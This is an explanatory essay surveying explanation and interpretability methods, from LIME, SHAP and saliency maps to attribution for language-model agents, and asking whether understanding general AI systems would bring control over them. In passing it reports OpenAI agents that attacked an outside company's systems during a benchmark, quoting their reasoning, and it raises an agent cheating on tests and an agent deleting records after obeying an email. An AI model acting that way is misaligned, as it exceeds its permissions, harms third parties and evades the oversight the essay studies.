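# Can interpretability scale from narrow models to general AI systems?

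## The question and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods for explaining why an AI system produced an output. Interpretability is the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, in terms people can understand. People wanted to explain AI before most of today's systems existed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points to MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s with a large component for explanation. But researchers developed most of today's XAI methods for narrow models, which do one task with a fixed kind of input and output. General systems handle tasks across many domains, including some they weren't specifically trained for. The question is whether these methods, or newer ones that look inside the network, can explain a general system, and if so, whether the explanations would help people control it.

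A narrow model, such as a bank's loan classifier, takes the numbers from an applicant's form and returns yes or no. Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that a rejected applicant wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it. An agent that a company assigns a week of software work doesn't produce a single yes or no to explain. It reads the existing code, makes a plan, writes and tests changes, drops one approach for another, and delivers a result at the end of the week. A manager may want to know why the agent dropped the first approach, or whether it cheated to pass the tests.

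### Networks, training and tokens

Both systems are neural networks. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative sum with zero, to produce one number. Suppose a neuron in a toy loan model receives income and debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, with weights of 0.5 and −0.6. For an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, it outputs 0.5 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.3. If the debt rises to $30,000, the sum falls to −0.3 and the neuron outputs zero.

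Real networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image model might pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Training sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method for a loan classifier, the bank supplies many past applications, each labelled as repaid or defaulted. A program runs each example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After enough rounds, the network sorts applicants well. The bank's engineers can print out every weight, but they learn almost nothing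 from the printout about why one applicant failed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. "You're sort of growing it," the safety researcher Alex Mallen told VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*.

The agent runs on a language model, and most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the network handles as lists of numbers. Its distinctive feature, attention, lets it use the most relevant earlier tokens when processing a new one. Developers first train it to predict the next token on a huge amount of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it, partly by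 rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The loan classifier runs one forward pass per applicant. A language model produces one token per forward pass, and software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. At an illustrative speed of fifty tokens a second, a week of uninterrupted writing takes about thirty million forward passes.

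Many of those tokens are not meant for the user but form a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. According to *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), this text helps because the basic architecture maps a sequence of inputs to a sequence of outputs and has no memory that it can revise as it goes. Intermediate tokens compensate for this, much as paper does for someone doing long division. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares the process to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

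People can read a model's chain of thought, but according to Chalmers it explains the model only if the written steps accurately reflect the internal ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark targeted an outside company's systems instead. VandeHei and Allen report that investigators later found this in one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These sentences seem to explain the agent's behavior, but they do so only if they meet Chalmers's condition.

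An agent is a model of this kind plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, and lets it act, look at the result and act again.

### Explanation and interpretability

An explanation is an answer to someone's question about why or how a system behaves as it does. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI (XAI), distinguishes three things that ordinary speech does not separate: the thing to explain, the procedure that explains it, and the product of that procedure. If an algorithm is used to explain a rejected loan application, for example, the product might be a list of scores for how much income, debt and other factors contributed. Researchers call such a list a feature attribution. Interpretation is the meaning that a person gives to the list.

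Authors disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia, and seven of them used the terms interchangeably. Ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of the particular output. Zhong found a similar split in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain its outputs. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, but that an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation. Many surveys treat the terms as synonyms.

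The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) identifies "terminological inconsistency" as a problem and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term, defined as a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead broadens interpretability to include whether outsiders can obtain the code, read how the training went and repeat it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) keeps "explanation" in quotation marks to signal doubt about how the term is currently used.

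Differences in terminology are mostly harmless if each author says what they mean, but a definition does harm when it settles a question that should stay open. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, including more precise control. This definition suits engineers because they can test whether it is met. But because it counts control as one form of understanding, it partly answers the question of whether understanding brings control. A looser definition treats understanding as having an account that answers a why or how question. Under that definition, an explanation can be true without being useful, and people can accept a false one because they find it satisfying.

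### One output, a whole model, or its training

A local explanation accounts for a single decision by the loan classifier, such as its refusal of one applicant. A global explanation, as *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes it, covers how the classifier treats applicants in general. Someone may also want to know how training produced the model, for example which past loans led it to treat self-employed applicants harshly. One old tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how an output would change if a given training example had counted slightly more or less.

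Explaining a model's individual outputs does not explain the model as a whole. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method can correctly highlight the label as the part of the picture that mattered, but it does not explain why CLIP relies on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which let them explain the error and predict the effect of other labels. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, since no one can test it on every possible input. They hope to gain this knowledge through mechanistic interpretability,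 which reverse-engineers the computation inside a trained network. It is also unclear which methods belong to that field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, long predate the term "mechanistic interpretability" but now often count as part of it.

With the agent, even "one output" needs care. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a static predictor as y = f(x): input x goes in, output y comes out, and the explanation concerns that one step. An agent's run they write as a trajectory,

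τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o what it observes in return. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence. So a request to explain what the agent did could mean explaining one token, one action such as deleting a file, or the week.

### General systems and AGI

Language models count as general systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term. It roughly means a general system that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive work, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory behind human intelligence tests, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory storage. A system that could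 not store new memories could therefore score at most 90%, however good it was at mathematics.

Other definitions measure something else. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades depth of performance separately from breadth. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks new to it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be settled under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but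 the definitions plainly measure different quantities.

The argument over what counts as AGI resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, one of the people who pioneered the idea, wants a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports both views. The question about interpretability can be asked without settling this argument, because a system that can carry out a week of software work and also answer questions about contract law already poses the problem.

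### Three senses of "scale"

When people ask whether interpretability scales, they may mean to larger networks, to broader abilities, or to abilities beyond human ones. These three have tended to grow together in language models and are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the others. Pocket calculators, as Musser points out, are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is also a narrow task that people cannot do.

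A method that takes an afternoon on a network with a few thousand weights may take far too long on one with hundreds of billions, or may produce more findings than anyone can read. Models that do many kinds of tasks are also harder to explain fully, since an account of how a model handles tax questions may not cover how it writes code. And where a system outperforms every human, people may not understand even a correct account of how it works. An account of a protein predictor, for example, could depend on concepts that biologists do not yet have.

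Networks can learn unfamiliar methods without any of this growth. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 comes to 2. It had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. Their success is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show whether interpretability can work on larger, broader or superhuman systems. Likewise, an interpretability method that runs on a very large network may still explain only one narrow behaviour of it.

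### The hope, in four premises

VandeHei and Allen write that AI companies admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". The European Commission's draft AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, also connected understanding with control. It called for whoever oversees a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene in its operation. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that as AI approaches AGI, explanation must become part of a system's design rather than something researchers add afterwards.

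Even if developers lack control because they don't understand their systems, it does not follow that understanding them would give developers control. The argument that explanations would lead to control over a general system needs four premises.

1. A usable explanation of a general system exists. Among all the true descriptions of the system, at least one is short enough for people to work with and accurate enough to predict the behaviour they care about. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* likens a model's interpretability to its description length, the length of the shortest full description of it. That suggests what failure would look like. Every account that predicted the agent well would turn out nearly as long as the network, and every shorter one would leave out something that mattered.

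2. Our methods can find it. A good explanation might exist and still lie out of reach. Researchers can test for this by planting a known mechanism in a network and checking whether a method recovers it. It would count against the premise if the method missed the mechanism, or produced an equally convincing story about a network with random weights. So would an explanation that names the responsible part of a network when changing that part makes no difference.

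3. People can check and use it. Giving an explanation does not guarantee that anyone takes it as intended, and Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as something to find out by observation. An experimenter can show the explanation to one group, withhold it from another, and ask both to predict the system's next outputs or catch its mistakes. If the groups did equally well, the premise would be in trouble. It would be in worse trouble if people accepted a false explanation as readily as a true one.

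4. Having it lets them control the system, in the sense that they can prevent, stop or change what it does. The evidence against this would be cases where people knew the cause and still could not act on it. A bank that learns its classifier relies on postcodes can delete the postcode and retrain, only to find that other inputs carry the same information back in. With the agent, a perfectly correct explanation might arrive on Thursday for something it did on Tuesday.

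The hope fails if any one of the four premises fails, though each can hold to a degree, or for one purpose and not another. All four might hold for the loan classifier and only some for the agent. People can also control a system without explaining it. A bank can cap the size of the loans its classifier approves, and a company can cut its agent off from the internet. Such measures don't refute any of the premises, but they affect how much control depends on them.

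## Explaining single predictions of narrow models

Most explanation methods for narrow models produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The best-known ways to compute them are LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps. Some researchers think banks and courts should use models that people can read directly instead of relying on any of these methods.

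### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may behave simply close to one input, as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres, so LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near that input. The user needs to be able to send the original model inputs and read its outputs, but doesn't need its weights.

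One of their examples was a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why it put a particular post under atheism, LIME follows these steps:

1. List the words in the post and treat each as either present or absent.
2. Make many copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability of "atheism".
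4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Copies that still resemble the post count most.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K words. Each word's coefficient is its score.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). Here L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the input x, πₓ is the weighting from step 4, and Ω penalises the complexity of g.

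The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right. But LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation made it obvious that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which testing on more of the same data could not reveal.

LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which greying out patches can't explain because the tone isn't in any one patch. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its deletions, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that sampling adds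 uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one score per input feature. They then asked which scores would satisfy three conditions: the base value and the scores should add up to the model's output, a missing feature should score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, its score should not fall.

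Only one set of scores meets all three conditions. These are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. For feature i in a set of features F, the score is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

S is a group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The last bracket is the change in output when i is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before i. So a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, if features are added one at a time in random order.

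Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. Adding it after B raises the output from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. A's score is the average of these gains, 0.4. Adding B raises the output by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

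However, models that behave differently can have the same scores. Suppose a second model outputs 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in the same four cases. A and B again score 0.4 and 0.3, but removing A lowers the first model's output to 0.4 and the second's only to 0.5. In the first model, the two features reinforce each other, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect evenly between them.

Real classifiers can't run with a blank where income should be, so SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) averages the model's output over the values a missing feature might take. Its base value is the model's average output when no feature is known. To simplify the calculation, users often assume that features are independent, in which case the average may include applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. An exact calculation must also cover every subset of features.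 Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

### Gradient saliency maps

For images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already proposed something much cheaper. Their method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class such as "dog":

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at the image I₀.

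S_c is the score for class c and I is the image. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient of S_c with respect to each pixel value in I. Training uses the same procedure to adjust weights, but here it continues back to the pixels. A colour pixel has three values, and the method keeps the largest of the three gradients. The result is a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

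These maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, although their network was trained only on image labels. Their method was wrong on 46.4% of test images in a 2013 competition. The winning method, which was trained on object locations, was wrong on 29.9%.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. A network may be so confident that no small change to any pixel matters, even though removing the whole dog would. Integrated Gradients, a later method, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. Like SHAP's, its scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the real image and the baseline.

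### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that all this effort is misplaced when a decision affects someone's liberty or health. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

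- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. An algorithm found the rules by minimising the share of people misclassified plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm includes a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

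Rudin also thinks that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation may also predict the outputs well for the wrong reasons. Because criminal history correlates with race in the data, an explanation based only on race could fairly accurately imitate a model that uses criminal history but not race.

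Rudin's case is strong for tables with meaningful columns. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data, and that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. But an imperfect explanation can still be useful. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw, and Rudin says that even an explained black box would have exposed the error in a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. She also accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, where "interpretable" is much harder to define. She proposes replacing a black box when an equally good readable model exists, but nobody has a readable model that can do a week of software work.

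### Tests of the explanations themselves

For several years researchers judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked right, for example whether a map highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures, even though it only marks outlines and uses no information about the network.

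They devised two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what birds look like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

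Plain gradients passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result: the correlation between its signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape stays visible regardless of what the network has learned.

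*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this by showing that the results of the weight test depend on the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object in a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. The 2018 failures therefore don't prove that the method ignores the model in general, though they do show that a map's plausible appearance isn't evidence that it explains anything.

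Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, went after SHAP and Integrated Gradients with mathematics. Their theorem covers any method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that when features don't interact, each feature's score is what it would be on its own. Suppose that a rejected applicant wants to use the scores to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower the approval score. Call the chance of a correct verdict Spec if it would raise the score and Sens if it would lower it, each in the worst case over all possible models. Then, whatever rule the applicant uses to read the scores,

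Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the applicant has no guarantee of beating a coin.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the applicant with a baseline, so their scores depend on how the model treats inputs far from this applicant. The proof uses this dependence. Changing the model only far from the applicant can give income any score, whether the model's output near the applicant rises or falls with income. Two models can therefore respond to a raise in opposite ways while both methods give income the same score. The construction needs only functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

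This is a worst-case result, so it may not describe a bank's classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution scores would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat random guessing on images.

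They recommend running the model again with changed inputs. For example, a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help can have the bank rerun the form with a higher income. For ten features of a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change matters, with no false alarms. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a loan form but not for a photograph.

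Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose a bank's classifier uses salary and tax paid, which carry almost the same information. Retraining may produce one version that relies on salary and another, equally accurate, that relies on tax. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the change but makes the ranking incomplete.

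### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation might fail these mathematical tests and still help the person who reads it. Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict a model's next decisions.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) collected more than 2,100 predictions of models' outputs from 32 students. On a table of personal data, where the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On movie reviews it raised accuracy by one point, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

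*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency methods in a larger study, with 1,150 people. One model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. After three short training sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Several methods also helped people predict a model that sorted leaves, but no method helped with a model that often confused two species of fox. Standard measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes, did not identify the useful methods. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

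Colin and colleagues suspect that attribution shows people where to look but not what matters there. Viewers can easily tell what matters when a patch of snow is highlighted, but when a fox's ear is highlighted, they still have to guess which property of the ear matters, because both species being compared have ears.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the usual doubt about whether the explanations were correct by simulating a classifier with a known rule. It labelled wiggly line charts by a single feature, a peak or a valley at a random position. The researchers could therefore show 200 participants heatmaps with a chosen degree of correctness.

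| Overlap of heatmap with the true region | Average accuracy in predicting the classifier |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with perfect heatmaps, some people did very well while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Only 14 of 51 could name the rule afterwards, though it was very simple. This fits the suspicion that heatmaps show where to look but not what matters there. The heatmap marked the right stretch of the line, but people still had to notice that the peaks and valleys mattered.

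### From a form to a paragraph

All the scoring methods work best under conditions that a loan classifier comes close to meeting. The application form has a fixed set of fields, each meaningful on its own, and the classifier produces one number to explain. The average applicant, for example, can serve as a reasonable baseline, although Bilodeau and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can change the results considerably. Next month's applicants resemble last month's, so averages over past data remain relevant.

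Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a language model and asks whether they may sublet. The model generates a 150-token paragraph saying that subletting is allowed with sixty days' notice. The tenant wants to know where the sixty days came from.

The inputs are words, and many mean little on their own. Deleting "not" from a clause, for example, reverses its meaning. The tenant could score whole sentences instead, but the choice of unit changes both the explanation and the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values for the words in a 300-word extract would require more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, whereas twenty sentences would require about a million.

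It is also unclear what baseline to compare a prompt with. Deleting the subletting clause from a lease doesn't make the lease neutral on subletting, because the law may supply a default rule. Blanking out words at random, as LIME does, produces garbled text unlike most of the model's training data, and the model may react to the garbling. There is no average prompt to use as a baseline either, because people ask language models about so many different things.

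The hardest assumption to preserve is that there is one output. The model made 150 predictions, and each token it wrote became an input to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The preceding words, "Le chien est", explain much of why "noir" came next, while "black" in the request gave the word its meaning. The same attribution method gives different scores depending on which of these the analyst sets out to explain, and analysts often publish scores without making clear which they chose.

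Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much earlier tokens contributed to a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The answers were up to 16 tokens long. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own words, 25% to the question, 10% to the developer's standing instructions and 36% to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. When only the prompt could receive credit, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Longer answers, including those with a chain of thought, contain far more of the model's own words, so the 29% figure may not apply to them.

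Even when most of the credit goes to the model's own earlier words, those words may have come from the lease. A tenant who overlooked this might conclude that the model invented the sixty days, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

The scores still picked out tokens that mattered to the prediction. The model in these experiments sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, which breaks the guarantee that Integrated Gradients' scores add up to the true total. In a test on 60 of the questions, they missed that total by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps along the path. But Nguyen found that in 91% of cases, removing the highest-scoring tokens first hurt the prediction more than removing tokens in random order.

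### Attribution for language models and agents

Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. One approach scores passages and treats the whole answer as the output. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed a search that finds the passages in a long context most responsible for an answer. They found that Shapley-type methods in this setting required a lot of computation, were less accurate than they could be, or both. For the tenant, such a search could narrow a long lease to a few clauses worth checking.

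*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that accounts for the influence of the model's own earlier output. CAGE draws a graph that links each generated piece of text to the prompt and to everything the model wrote before it. The influences on each piece add up to one, and the method traces them back along every path. Suppose that 0.4 of the influence on the sentence about sixty days comes from clause 7 and 0.6 from an earlier sentence of the answer, which in turn came entirely from clause 12. CAGE then attributes 0.6 of the sentence to clause 12, an influence that a method linking the answer straight to the prompt could miss. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%.

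A model can also answer from what it learned in training, and current methods handle this badly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested TracLLM and three other methods by comparing passage scores before and after further training taught a model the same information. A passage that supports the answer still supports it after that training, yet for one model, Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The methods correctly measure the effect of removing a passage, but that effect is small if the model already knows the content. For example, if sixty days is a common notice period, the clause that proves the answer right could score close to zero. A low score may therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it, and Trinh and colleagues could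 not adapt any of the methods to tell these apart.

Explanations of an agent's behavior usually attribute an action to items in the agent's history. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) splits that history into components, each a single observation or action, and estimates how they influenced a later step. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark for ranking components by influence, where the components include messages, tool calls and memories. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues against methods that look for a single "primary" component. Its method takes an auditor's question in ordinary language and returns the relevant sources and the chain of evidence connecting them to the action.

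If an agent deletes a customer's records after reading an email from a stranger, methods like these may well identify the email. But they can't explain why the model treated it as an instruction, because that depends on the network's internal computation, which a ranking of inputs doesn't describe.

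## What changes when the system is general

A loan classifier reads a form, returns one of two answers and keeps no memory of the applicant. A general system can write any text, learn a task from its prompt, reason at length in a partly random way, use tools and a memory, and work alongside other agents. It may also contain knowledge that no person has. Each of these properties makes explanation harder, and today's agents have most of them. Game-playing systems have only a few, so they are a good place to start.

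### An agent in a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. Here the reward was for collecting the coin. At each step the network takes in one image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, plus a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level. The researchers gave it no memory, so that they would never need more than one image to explain an action.

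Hilton and colleagues traced the value back to activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, rather than to pixels as a saliency map would. They compressed those activations into a few recurring patterns, several of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. A viewer could watch a game and see which objects raised or lowered the value.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy hid a buzzsaw by moving in front of it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw and drifted too far right to avoid it when it reappeared. In another case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

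To test their account, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that they had found something the network uses. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must still have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

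Variety in training also mattered. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two members of the team rated whether the patterns in each network made sense. On average, they judged 20% of the patterns interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the idea that varied training produces readable features "highly unproven". If it is right, general systems have an advantage, because their training data is extremely varied. However, CoinRun varies only the layout of its objects, and the researchers found readable features only for objects.

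On ordinary levels, the coin was always at the end. In later tests on altered levels, a CoinRun agent headed for the end of the level rather than the coin. An attribution that shows the coin raising the value can therefore be accurate on ordinary levels and still mislead people about what the agent will do elsewhere.

### Chess knowledge that people lack

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In a 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues say they chose AlphaZero because it plays better than any person and was given no human concepts. A network that learns from images labelled by people may contain such concepts only because people put them there.

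In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents human concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and used ordinary chess software to calculate each concept's value in each position. For every layer, and at many points in training, they trained a probe to predict that value from the layer's activations. They compared the results with probes trained on the raw board and on an untrained network.

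Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The relative values the network placed on the pieces also converged on those human players use. So a superhuman system that teaches itself can still arrive at ideas that people recognise.

But probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to define. When McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network, accuracy typically levelled off around the tenth of its twenty blocks, which suggests that the later blocks compute things that were not on the researchers' list. They also broke down the later activations into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of them. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, so they did not explain the moves the full system plays.

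Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that nobody had defined. They represent a concept as a vector v in the network's activation space. When AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, their method looks for a simple v for which v·z is higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected one, where z is the activations at that step.

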